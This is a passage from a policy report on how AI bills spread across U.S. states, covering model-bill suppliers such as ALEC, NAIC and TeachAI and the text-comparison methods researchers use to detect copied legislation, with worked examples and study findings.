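Even when legislators share a party, someone has to bring them the bill. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) stresses the people who carry policies across state lines, including officials, activists and businesspeople. *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (Tyler and Gerken, 2021) makes the bolder claim that the real laboratories are organized national networks of interest groups, activists and funders.

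Tyler and Gerken begin with the same obstacles as the economists. State officials are short of money and have weak incentives to invent policies that others can copy, yet states keep producing new ones. Tyler and Gerken argue that the networks do most of the work of developing these policies and give politicians a reason to support them. In Iowa, for example, Republicans won full control of the state government in the 2016 elections and soon rewrote the law on public sector unions, drawing heavily on an ALEC proposal. A think tank in the conservative State Policy Network published briefs in favor of the bill. Americans for Prosperity, a group that the Koch brothers founded, ran advertisements and pressed lawmakers to publicly pledge their support.

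A network of this kind tries to pass its policy wherever it can win, so it has little reason to vary the text for researchers to compare or to fit it closely to one state. If Tyler and Gerken are right, the number of independent AI policies being tried is closer to the number of networks with their own designs than to the number of states. They therefore advise courts to stop trying to protect state autonomy for the sake of experiments and instead set fair rules for competition between networks.

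But the group that supplies a draft does not decide what becomes law. Jansa and colleagues found that professional legislatures rewrote more even when the policy came with a model bill, and some changes, such as Oklahoma's workplace clause, were substantial. DellaVigna and Kim found that location, demographics and voters' opinions all still predicted adoption in recent decades, which suggests that local conditions matter too. This argument is convincing for California or New York, whose legislatures have the staff to rewrite a bill. It is much less convincing for a legislature that meets for a few weeks and has hardly any staff, where a supplier's text is most likely to pass unchanged.

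Networks can also add variety if rival ones offer different designs, so how much state bills vary depends partly on who the suppliers are and what they want.

### Who writes the templates

Companies that sell in every state save money when the rules are identical, and more when the rules are light. The tobacco industry pursued both goals when it campaigned for state laws that would override increasingly strict local smoking rules, as Shipan and Volden recount. A company or trade group can also influence a bill without writing all of it, as CCIA did with New Hampshire's chatbot bill.

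ALEC, the best-known legislators' association, now offers templates for AI bills. A working group of state lawmakers has also coordinated text on AI. Members of such groups receive bill text directly and can file it themselves.

Advocacy groups on the left have built their own supply of bills. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Why U.S. Conservatives Shape Legislation across the Fifty States* describes how progressive donors put millions of dollars into the State Innovation Exchange in 2014. The exchange absorbed three smaller groups, one of which brought a large online library of progressive bills. Conservatives still had much more success in the states, partly because their national groups had more money.

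The Uniform Law Commission is made up of lawyers appointed by state governments. It drafts nonpartisan acts on subjects where uniformity is useful in itself, such as commercial contracts and property. It is a major source of state law. Of the just over 700 policies in the main database that DellaVigna and Kim used, 187 came from the commission. Its act on transferring property to children spread in no clear geographic or political pattern. Comparing the texts of laws may therefore reveal a common source that a map of adoptions would not show.

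Some groups keep their model bills private, which can make the source of a bill's text harder to find. To work out which of their 12 policies had a model bill, Jansa and colleagues searched the web and news coverage, and in one case asked a lobbyist. They admit they may have missed some.

### The insurance commissioners' AI bulletin

Insurance regulators copy one another openly. The states regulate most insurance, but many insurers operate nationally, so the states' chief regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2023 regulators from 15 states worked together on a model bulletin about insurers' use of AI. Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight* reports that they released three versions for public comment. NAIC adopted the bulletin on December 4, 2023.

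A bulletin is a regulator's notice to the industry, and a commissioner can usually issue one without a legislative vote. According to McDermott (2024), this one reminds insurers that existing law, including the ban on unfair trade practices, applies to decisions they make with AI. It also calls for a written AI program. Quarles' *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin* lists the subjects as governance, consumer notice, risk management and internal controls, outside vendors, and answering regulators' inquiries.

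By early 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin (Mills, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, 2026). Quarles had already counted 24 states in March 2025, most likely including the District, so adoption seems to have nearly stopped after a quick first fifteen months. Quarles found little or no material change from the model text, but in April 2026 an NAIC representative said only that about half the states had adopted it "in full or in part" (Hilton, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, 2026). The NAIC also warns in its own list of adopters that a listed state's version may not have every element of the model (NAIC, 2026).

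Another four states have related rules or guidance of their own, by the count in Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*. Lumenova AI (2026), a software vendor, names them as California, Colorado, New York and Texas. Suppose the 24 adopters have identical texts and the other four have nothing in common with the bulletin or one another. Leinster and Cobbold's index of order 2 then gives:

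D = 1 / [(24/28)² + 4 × (1/28)²] ≈ 1.35

The 28 jurisdictions have the diversity of about one and a third equally common designs. Weighting by population would raise the figure, because California, Texas and New York are among the four largest states.

The low number is less worrying here than it would be for a new and untested duty, because the bulletin mostly restates existing law. Lumenova AI also notes that insurers can show compliance by alternative means, so they can try different methods under one text and regulators can compare them.

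The regulators are now also coordinating enforcement, which legislatures that copy a statute seldom do. Mondaq found little sign of enforcement in the spring of 2025. In 2026, twelve states began testing a shared tool for examining how insurers govern their AI, and in September Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the association was expanding the trial. If other states adopt the tool, insurers that already face similar text across states will also face similar questions from regulators.

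A state that adopts the shared text can still add to it later. Connecticut issued the bulletin in February 2024, less than three months after NAIC approved it. In December 2026, the state proposed that insurers keep testing the AI they use to price policies and handle claims, and that they have a way to stop unauthorized actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

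## How copied text is detected

The 1,208 AI bills that MultiState counted in 2025 form about 729,000 pairs, too many to compare by hand, so researchers use software to find the few pairs worth reading side by side. Quarles could check the insurance bulletins for changes without software because there were only about two dozen short notices to read. Political scientists and journalists developed the methods on older subjects such as self-defense and tax credits, and the ACLU and Brown University have since applied text comparison to AI bills.

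### From bill text to a list of matches

Researchers start by collecting the bills, usually from a service that gathers them from legislatures' websites. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, although some states' records did not cover the whole period. A company's or advocacy group's template won't be in such a collection unless someone finds and adds it.

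Software then cleans the text by stripping out tables, symbols and formatting. It sometimes also reduces words to their stems, so that "walks" and "walking" both become "walk."

Boilerplate is harder to remove. Every bill in a state may open with the same enacting clause, and long stretches of shared procedure can look like copied policy. Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, dropped subsections with standard headings, which removed about 15 percent of the subsections in their federal bills. Linder and colleagues instead reduced the score of any match that resembled many other matches:

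adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen matches)

A match with a raw score of 100 and an average similarity of 0.6 would fall to 40. This adjustment avoids a strict division between policy and procedure, but it could understate copying in a collection made up only of AI bills. If twenty states copied the same definition of "high risk," that definition would be common text, and the adjustment would lower its score.

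Researchers also have to choose the unit of comparison. A copied page in a hundred-page bill barely affects a score for the whole bill, so Kim and colleagues split bills into subsections, which averaged about 155 words.

A set of 500,000 bills forms about 125 billion pairs, too many for even fast computers to compare in detail. Linder and colleagues used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each bill and ran the slower comparison only on those. An earlier study of Congress had required two bills to share at least five ten-word strings. Linder and colleagues thought this too strict for fifty legislatures, because a different state name or format can keep a string from matching.

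Researchers then set a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A high threshold gives high precision (most flagged pairs are real matches) but low recall (many real matches go unflagged). Someone should still read the flagged pairs. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, told users of its *Copy, Paste, Legislate* tracker to inspect matches by eye, because bills can contain identical language without being model legislation.

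### Four ways to compare two texts

Cosine similarity treats each text as a list of word counts. Software multiplies each word's count in one text by its count in the other and adds up the products. It then adds up the squared counts in each text, multiplies the two sums, and divides the first total by the square root of the result. The score is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Word order has no effect, so "the developer shall pay the deployer" and "the deployer shall pay the developer" score 1.

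Bills on the same subject can also get high similarity scores because they need the same vocabulary. The Center for Public Integrity describes two rival sets of model bills on puppy mills, one that bans the sale of commercially bred dogs and cats and another that stops cities from passing such bans. A comparison of word counts could easily group them together.

Another method is to search for strings of consecutive words that appear in both texts. Outside boilerplate, two drafters are unlikely to write the same ten words in a row by chance. But one changed word breaks every string that contains it, so a drafter who changes every tenth word leaves no ten-word string intact. The number of shared strings can also exaggerate copying, because strings overlap and a copied 30-word passage contains 21 ten-word strings.

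Local alignment tolerates small edits. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published the best-known version in 1981 to match genetic sequences. Software lays the words of one text along one side of a grid and those of the other text along another. Each cell holds the score of the best match that ends at that pair of words, which is the largest of four numbers:

M(i, j) = max{ M(i − 1, j − 1) + s, M(i − 1, j) − g, M(i, j − 1) − g, 0 }

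Here s is a reward if word i of one text matches word j of the other and a penalty otherwise, and g is the penalty for skipping a word. The zero lets a match begin anywhere, so the method can find one copied paragraph in two otherwise unrelated bills. The best match ends at the highest number in the grid, and the software traces it back from there until it reaches a zero.

The method follows the order of the words, so it can miss much of a copied bill if the sponsor has rearranged the paragraphs. Scores also rise with the length of the matching passage, so long boilerplate can outrank a short but important duty.

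Fuzzy sentence matching is meant to catch paraphrases. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning, and software measures how similar two lists are by calculating their cosine similarity. Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, used this method and looked for shared strings in AI guidance for schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico. They treated a score of 0.80 as a close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as verbatim.

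Memon and colleagues found 88 shared sentences at the 0.98 similarity level and 6,239 shared ten-word strings. Wyoming had used a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. The usual error with embeddings is treating sentences on the same subject as equivalent even when they impose different duties, as in Baral's tests with "must" and "may."

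### A one-word change in a copied clause

Suppose a bill in one state contains this clause:

> Any employer using automated software to screen job applicants shall notify each person in writing and offer a human review.

Suppose one state's bill requires employers to give applicants a written notice and a human review, and a second state copies the bill but changes "and" to "or." Employers in the second state can choose which to provide, and since a notice is cheaper, few applicants there are likely to get a review.

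Each version has 20 words, none repeated, and the two versions share 19. Their cosine similarity is therefore 19 / √(20 × 20) = 0.95.

For local alignment, Linder and colleagues used values that an earlier team had tuned on 165 bills labeled by experts: 3 points for a matching word, −2 for a mismatch and −3 for a skipped word. The first 15 words of the two clauses match, which gives 45 points. The changed word reduces the score to 43, and the last four words raise it to 55. An exact copy would score 60, so the edit lowers the score by about 8 percent. In a 2,000-word bill with no other changes, the same edit would remove 5 of 6,000 points.

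An exemption can affect the alignment score even less. If the second state keeps "and" but adds "unless the employer has fewer than 50 workers" to the end, many employers are exempt. The alignment score is still a perfect 60 because the best match ends just before the exemption. Cosine similarity falls to 0.86, but the drop would be far smaller in a full-length bill.

Real bills have similar edits. Linder and colleagues matched a New Jersey bill on a renewable energy tax credit with a Georgia bill at a score of 110, which is high for their data. The New Jersey bill required taxpayers to take the credit in five installments, while the Georgia bill required four.

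### Testing the scores on 500,000 bills

Linder and colleagues scored about 225 million pairs of bills from different states. The median score was 18. About 1.3 million pairs scored above 100, and about 43,000 scored above 1,000.

Researchers tested whether high scores indicate similar policies by using tables from the National Conference of State Legislatures, each of which lists bills on one subject. They found 1,000 of the listed bills in their own collection, which gave about 490,000 pairs of bills from different states. In 6 percent of these pairs, both bills came from the same table. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to share a table, but most pairs that shared a table scored lower.

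Local alignment scored 0.17 on a standard summary of precision and recall across all thresholds, compared with 0.15 for cosine similarity and 0.06 for random guessing. A perfect method would score 1. Local alignment's improvement over cosine similarity, which uses simple word counts, was statistically significant but small. Some of the apparent misses may not be errors, since bills in the same table share a subject but not necessarily a rule.

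Linder and colleagues also compared the scores with data on which states tend to follow which others, inferred from when states adopted earlier policies. Pairs in which one state had a record of following the other had total scores about 46 percent higher than other pairs.

The last check compared the scores of about 90 million pairs of bills with the ideological distance between their sponsors. For a typical pair, that distance had little relation to the score. But the highest scores were concentrated among pairs whose sponsors had similar views, which suggests that a high score reflects similarity in political direction as well as subject.

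A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills make similar proposals, but a low score is weak evidence that they differ.

Linder and colleagues then used the scores to compare the parties and found that bills by Republicans in different states resembled one another more than Democrats' bills did. About 0.66 percent of Republican pairs scored above 100, compared with 0.43 percent of Democratic pairs. The average scores were close, at 14.2 for Republicans and 13.2 for Democrats. The rates did not differ significantly for scores above 1,000, though the Republican rate was again higher above 5,000, a score very few pairs reached.

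According to Linder and colleagues, the gap exists because Republicans share a broad conservative agenda, while Democrats are a coalition of groups whose aims vary more from state to state. A larger supply of conservative model bills could also produce it, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. The data end in 2015, so they don't show whether the gap exists in AI bills.

### The 2019 search for copied bills

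In 2019, *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of how many bills came from known templates. Reporters found more than 2,100 model bills by searching interest groups' websites and news coverage and by asking lobbyists and lawmakers. They compared these with nearly one million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018.

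The Center for Public Integrity explains the scoring. Software compared a bill with a model only if the two had a subject keyword in common, such as "guns," and shared a string of at least six words. It then gave the pair up to 100 points based on three things:

- the length of the longest shared string
- the number of shared strings of five or more words
- the number of shared strings of ten or more words

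The newspapers counted a bill as copied if it scored 80 or higher. CommonWealth Beacon's *ctrl c democracy* gives the total as 10,163, or about 1 percent of the bills. More than 2,100 of the copied bills became law, according to the Center for Public Integrity. That is slightly more than 20 percent, while MultiState estimates that under 15 percent of bills in general become law. Copied bills may therefore be somewhat more likely to pass, but this could be because the groups that write model bills also lobby for them.

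The 1 percent figure understates copying. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the threshold were probably copies. Their list of model bills was also far from complete, and the software could not detect borrowed ideas that had been reworded.

Asking sponsors wouldn't have produced a reliable count either. *USA Today* interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and about half knew they had sponsored model legislation. Another 20 said they did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Five insisted the bill was their own work, although several passages in each matched a model almost word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, put his name on 72 copied bills, more than any other state lawmaker, but was the main sponsor of only one.

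The Center for Public Integrity later compared nearly 1.2 million bills with one another, so it could find shared text without having the template. At least 47,000 bills, or about 4 percent, overlapped significantly with a bill in another state. This figure is higher partly because it includes text that states took from each other, and because a bill could qualify without being almost entirely copied. The Center closed in 2025 and its website is now an archive, so anyone studying the latest AI bills needs another tool.

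### Tracing a law to a state or an interest group

The closest match to a law depends on which texts are in the collection. Garrett and Jansa (*Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, 2015) therefore compared state laws with interest groups' model bills as well as with each other. They studied two policies: limits on insurance coverage for abortion and the right to use force in self-defense. They used cosine similarity to link each law to the state law or model bill it most resembled, forming a network. For both policies, an interest group's model bill was at the center, rather than the law of an early-adopting state.

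Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law scored 0.948 for similarity to ALEC's model in Jansa and Garrett (2015), *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, and 88.0 out of 100 for similarity to Florida's law in a separate study by Jansa and colleagues. The texts may have been prepared differently in the two studies, but the scores suggest that ALEC's model was the more direct source. A researcher without the model would probably have concluded that Oklahoma copied Florida. Florida may still be the original source, because ALEC promoted its model after Florida had passed a similar law.

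Garrett and Jansa chose to study policies for which interest groups had circulated model bills. Their study shows that these groups can be the main source of state laws, but because of that choice, it can't show how often they are.

### What similarity scores leave out

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show who copied whom. Filing dates can help, but a draft may circulate privately for months before anyone files it. If three states use the same private template, software will find three matching bills, and the earliest will look like the source of the other two.

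Acknowledgments are also an incomplete guide to copying. Memon and colleagues found 61 cases in which one state's school guidance cited another state, but the citing state acknowledged adopting something specific in only eight of them. Wyoming credited Washington for material it had adapted, but it also used a template from the nonprofit TeachAI, which a search limited to citations of other states would miss.

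Text matching also misses ideas that a sponsor has rewritten. If five states each put Colorado's approach to high-risk AI into their own words, the software could count five designs instead of one, which would make Leinster and Cobbold's index too high. If the software missed a new exemption, it would treat two different rules as one, which would make the index too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

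### Classifiers trained on bills

Kim and colleagues tried to address some of these problems by training language models on human judgments. Annotators sorted 4,721 pairs of subsections from federal bills into five classes: identical, almost identical, related, partially related and unrelated. Identical and almost identical text are in separate classes because one word can change a policy, as when "tax credit" becomes "tax exemption."

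The best model scored 79.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 37.7 for a classifier that used only local alignment scores. The best model scored 96.9 on identical pairs but only 51.9 on partially related pairs, where the annotators also agreed least.

The model's advantage was smaller on 1,091 pairs of longer sections, mainly from bills related to the Affordable Care Act, that another team had labeled. It classified 52 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with 43 percent for local alignment.

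Training may also have made the model less sensitive to small edits. To expand the data, Kim and colleagues created 10,000 artificial pairs. For the "almost identical" class, they used software to swap a few words or replace them with synonyms. The extra pairs improved the model's overall performance, but they could also lead it to treat a change of a word or two as minor even when it alters a clause's meaning, as when "and" becomes "or."

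Newer tools can search for similar policies without relying on similar wording. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses embeddings to compare 91 complete policy documents with written descriptions of policy attributes. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes giving a language model a searchable database of bills, along with tools for scoring their similarity, so it can gather evidence of copying. These methods could find reworded bills that string matching would miss, but bills that match in subject or purpose may not impose the same duties.

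Baral's results suggest that researchers could use alignment to find the sentences that differ between two related bills, then use a model trained to judge implication to flag changes in meaning. A lawyer would still have to read the flagged sentences, along with any new definitions and exemptions.

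## What text comparison has found in AI bills

Researchers comparing the text of AI bills have found few matches with known templates and little copying between states. Yet several states took up closely related bills on chatbots and frontier models in 2026. Both can be true because the researchers tested few templates, studied bills from before 2026, and measured copying as a share of all bills filed.

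### Matches with three templates

The largest comparison so far is the ACLU and Brown University study, which Pham and colleagues published in January 2026. They searched a public database for about fifty terms, such as "facial recognition" and "large language model," and collected 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 240 from Congress and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C. They tried to screen out bills that mentioned a term only in passing, and they excluded budget bills and Puerto Rico's bills, which are generally in Spanish.

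They then compared the bills with three templates. The first, a copy of which Recorded Future News obtained, reportedly came from Workday, a large human resources company. The second was the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, released in December 2023. The third was the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, which ALEC finalized in August 2024.

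Software split each document into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. It scored pairs of sentences by how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other, so a score of 80 percent means that roughly four-fifths of the characters match in order. Pham and colleagues called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 percent or more against the bill. The labels on their bar chart give these counts:

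| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | In Congress | In the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All three | 7 | 10 | 8 | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The state matches total 20 (7 + 9 + 4) out of 1,564, or 1.3 percent, compared with 5 out of 240, or 2.1 percent, in Congress. The chart doesn't show whether any bill matched two templates, so the number of distinct bills could be a little lower. Illinois, New York and Washington each had matches to both the Workday and Lawyers' Committee templates.

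The method did well on a case with a known answer. The Lawyers' Committee's template was the basis for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a U.S. Senate bill that the committee and the ACLU endorsed. The comparison showed that the bill follows the template almost sentence by sentence but omits the part on data security. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study, counts 11 other bills that share substantial language with the template. With the Senate bill, that matches the total of 12 in the table.

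The Workday results are harder to interpret. Three bills from 2023 matched the company's template, but the template became public only in March 2024. Workday may have shown it to legislators privately before then, or the template's drafters may have borrowed from the bills. Pham and colleagues say they cannot tell which. They suggest that press coverage and opposition may partly explain why matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The fall could also be chance, since there were so few bills and the 2025 data cover only three and a half months.

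### What the 1.3 percent measures

In the study, 1.3 percent of state bills closely matched one of three documents. The study did not systematically compare the state bills with one another, so this figure is not an estimate of how many AI bills contain copied text.

The 2019 newspaper investigation matched about 1 percent of bills on all subjects using more than 2,100 templates. Just three templates matched 1.3 percent of AI bills. The scoring rules differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that sponsors of AI bills copy less than other legislators do.

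The rate also depends on which bills go into the denominator. Pham and colleagues sorted their bills by subject into seven overlapping clusters, using a topic model, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. One cluster, with 288 state bills, covers consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, which is also the subject of the Workday and Lawyers' Committee templates. If all 16 state bills that matched those two templates belong to this cluster, the rate there is 5.6 percent, more than four times the overall figure.

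The largest cluster, on synthetic content and generative AI, has 497 state bills, at least one from every state. None of the three templates was written mainly for that subject. Pham and colleagues suggest future research on whether these bills copy one another more than bills on other subjects do.

Some bills in the sample have little to do with AI, such as a Virginia bill that requires hospital emergency departments to have a physician on duty and a Texas resolution that congratulates a high school team on winning an agricultural issues forum. No AI template could match such bills, so including them lowers the copying rate.

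Some copied bills probably also fell below the threshold. Reporters at The Record, the news site of Recorded Future News, had identified six state bills that resembled Workday's template. One of them, Connecticut's SB 2, had too few matching sentences to count in the ACLU and Brown study. The study's software found an Oklahoma bill, HB 3835, that the reporters had not listed.

The way the researchers prepared the text could also hide copying. They used only the latest version of each bill, so copying might no longer show if a committee had heavily rewritten the bill. They also shortened 245 bills that ran over 5,000 words, keeping the opening and the passages around their search terms, which left an average of 23 percent of the words. Text copied from an AI template would often be close enough to a search term to be kept, but copied enforcement clauses and exemptions might have been cut.

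### Repetition within states

Eunji Emily Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 dissertation at Georgia Tech, compared state AI bills with one another instead of with templates. The data are the full texts of more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. Kim found four patterns of similarity:

- Legislators reintroduce a bill in a later session of the same legislature.
- Legislators file near-duplicates within a single session, which Kim describes as symbolic.
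- Bills in different states use similar rhetoric.
- Legislators reuse text from another state's earlier session, but only to a limited extent.

Kim concludes that similar text often reflects legislative routine and political signaling rather than the direct spread of policy between states. A 2026 conference paper, *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, likewise reports that copying between states is rare and mostly involves definitions, while repetition within a state is common. Both studies cover the same years and more than 600 bills, so the paper probably uses Kim's data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

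Repetition within a state raises the number of bills without introducing new policies. A sponsor may be refiling a bill that expired, or filing one mainly to show concern about a subject in the news. Neither practice is evidence of whether Ohio's proposals differ from Oregon's.

Kim found little reuse of other states' bills from earlier sessions, which bears on the laboratory argument. A legislature that waited for another state's results and then copied its law would produce this kind of match. The shortage of matches is only weak evidence that states don't learn from one another, though, because few AI laws had been in force long enough by 2025 to have results.

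Shared definitions can matter even when two bills otherwise differ, because the definition of an AI system or a developer often determines which companies must comply. If many states used the same definitions, companies would face less of the confusion that Thierer described to Congress. But matching definitions don't show that one state copied another, because both may have taken the wording from a federal statute or a technical standard.

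### Counting proposals instead of bills

Even without copying between states, the number of bills would exaggerate the number of policies. In *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, Langehennig and Roney (2026) searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 that they were confident were about AI. They used a language model, with human checks, to classify each bill as regulatory, promotional or procedural. They classed 61.7 percent (about 1,930 bills) as regulatory. One in four was purely procedural, meaning it set up a task force, study or report and created no substantive policy. The remaining 13 percent or so promoted AI.

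The two researchers also run a public tracker at the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data (CAID). According to CAID's *Tracking AI Policy in the U.S. States*, legislators introduced 657 bills in 2025 that were mainly about AI, a little over half of MultiState's broader count for that year. The tracker separately lists bills that only touch on AI. According to CAID's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, its developers checked their search terms against about 650 bills they had classified by hand to reduce false matches. They dropped 36 patterns, including words such as "bias" and "temperature" that often appear in unrelated bills.

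A regulatory bill doesn't necessarily regulate AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) identifies 295 of 980 AI bills tracked by the National Conference of State Legislatures, or 30.1 percent, as setting obligations for industry. That is about half the share that Langehennig and Roney found to be regulatory. The samples cover different years, but much of the gap probably comes from bills that regulate government agencies or individuals, such as people who distribute deepfakes.

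Study groups account for a large part of the remainder. In the ACLU and Brown sample, 409 state bills fall in the task force cluster. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that set up AI committees through legislation or executive orders, and 18 of those committees have published reports. That is about 13 task force bills per state with a committee, although some of the bills would have created more specialized groups, such as Connecticut's proposed task force on AI and the state workforce.

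A bill that creates a study group doesn't test a rule, so it isn't a policy bet in the sense used here, but it may help a legislature choose a rule. *Regulating AI* cites earlier research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have contributed to this, or states that already wanted to regulate AI may have been more likely to create them.

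Leinster and Cobbold's diversity index shows how much the treatment of these bills matters. Suppose the only copied bills among the 1,564 state bills were the 20 that matched a template, in groups of 7, 9 and 4, and every other text was entirely distinct. The index of order 2 would then be:

D = 1,564² / (7² + 9² + 4² + 1,544) ≈ 1,447

By this measure, copying hardly reduces diversity at all. But now suppose an analyst treats the 409 task force bills as one design, because they all propose to study AI, and treats the other 1,155 bills as distinct:

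D = 1,564² / (409² + 1,155) ≈ 15

Neither figure is a realistic estimate of diversity, because most bills aren't wholly distinct, task forces differ in what they study, and some of the 409 bills also belong to other clusters. The order 2 index is also very sensitive to one large group. Still, comparing purposes instead of texts changes the result by a factor of about a hundred, far more than the template matches do. An analyst interested in policy bets would do better to leave out the task force bills.

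Companion bills and reintroductions reduce the count further. A proposal that sponsors file in both chambers in two successive sessions has four bill numbers. If sponsors filed each regulatory proposal 1.5 times on average, Langehennig and Roney's 1,930 regulatory bills would represent about 1,290 proposals, or about 965 at two filings each. These averages are illustrations, because Langehennig and Roney classify individual bills and Kim describes repetition without giving the average number of filings per proposal.

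The busiest legislatures affect such totals disproportionately. CAID's tracker lists 252 bills mainly about AI from New York since 2019 and 158 each from California and Massachusetts, together about a fifth of the national total of 2,736. Companion bills filed in New York can therefore add more to the national count than all the AI bills from several smaller states.

### School guidance and the TeachAI template

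Memon and colleagues compared school guidance with a template written for the same subject. Their study covers 36 documents totaling 1,539 pages. A state education department can issue guidance without a vote in the legislature, and districts have no legal duty to follow it. Copying may therefore be easier in guidance than in a bill, which has to pass committees and two chambers.

Three of the 36 jurisdictions (Wyoming, West Virginia and Utah), or about 8 percent, copied or adapted the TeachAI template. The template's sponsors have a wider influence. Twenty-eight of the documents cite TeachAI. Code.org, a nonprofit that helped launch TeachAI, appears in 16, as does Digital Promise, another nonprofit. The three organizations wrote TeachAI's toolkit together.

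Apart from these groups and a common set of federal laws and agencies, the states mostly cited different sources. Of the 328 sources they cited, 219 appear in only one state's guidance. A typical pair of states shared about one in eight of the sources that either cited. States in the same region had no more sources in common than states far apart, as one would expect if ideas spread through national organizations rather than between neighbors.

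The documents also cover similar subjects without sharing much text. All but one discuss data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias, yet Memon and colleagues found only 88 nearly identical shared sentences. Departments that write separately may cover the same subjects because they face the same federal privacy laws and share worries about cheating. Comparing topics would make the documents look almost alike, even though most would count as different in a text comparison.

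Memon and colleagues also found little sign that states had fitted their guidance to local needs. States with more rural residents, English learners or students with disabilities were no more likely to mention those groups. Tribal communities were the exception. In states whose guidance mentioned them, the median share of Native students was 10.3 percent, compared with 0.4 percent elsewhere. Political leaning had no clear relation to what the guidance covered. But with only 36 documents and yes-or-no coding, the tests could have missed moderate differences, and they did not measure how well each document covered a subject.

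The authors describe the states as "interdependent" rather than independent laboratories. One of them, Memon, helped write Washington's guidance, which is among those that other states cite most. The conclusion is sound for school guidance, but it can't be applied to legislation. Even a single state's guidance and laws can differ. Eight of the documents discuss the possible harms of AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners, but five of those eight states had not passed a law on the subject.

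### Why low copying rates are compatible with bill families

Copying can look rare in a large collection even when it is everywhere. Imagine 600 bills that consist entirely of 60 families, each with ten identical bills in ten different states. Every bill has nine twins among the other 599, so the share of pairs that match is:

9/599 ≈ 1.5 percent

A researcher could correctly report that more than 98 percent of the pairs differ, even though every bill is a copy or has been copied. The diversity index would be 60, a tenth of the number of bills. A low rate of matching pairs therefore doesn't rule out large families of copied bills. To find them, researchers need to group the matching bills and report each group's size.

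Families can also matter much more among laws than among bills. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that only California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, and that all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that represents startups, describes the Illinois law as tracking the transparency requirements of the other two and adding an audit. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 268 state AI laws from the start of 2025 through July 1, 2026. Three laws are about 1 percent of that total, but they are the only state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so their small share doesn't reflect how much they matter to developers of those models.

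The largest recent families of bills also came too late for these studies. The ACLU and Brown sample ends in mid-April 2025, and Kim's also ends in 2025. IAPP reports that in the 2026 session, legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced frontier bills that followed the lead of California and New York. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By September, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found common themes in those laws but significant differences in which products they cover and what they require.

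New sources of bill text had also appeared by then. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their main products. The ACLU and Brown study had no Google template to compare bills against, so its software could not have traced a bill to one.

The content of the bills also changed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) argues that most earlier AI bills were harmless, and that many of them created study committees or punished people who distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In 2026, according to the paper, many more bills would put new rules on the development or use of AI. Companies and advocacy groups have stronger reasons to influence these newer bills, so low rates of copying among the earlier ones are a poor guide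 to copying in the newer ones.

No text-reuse study of the 2026 state bills appears to have been published. The closest recent work, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, rates policy documents on their attributes instead of looking for copied passages, and documents with very different purposes can get similar scores. For example, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a federal bill, and President Trump's January 2026 semiconductor tariffs differ by no more than 0.02 on any of ten scores. Measuring how much the 2026 state bills share would require comparing their provisions.

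## High-risk AI bills: one widely shared design with few enactments

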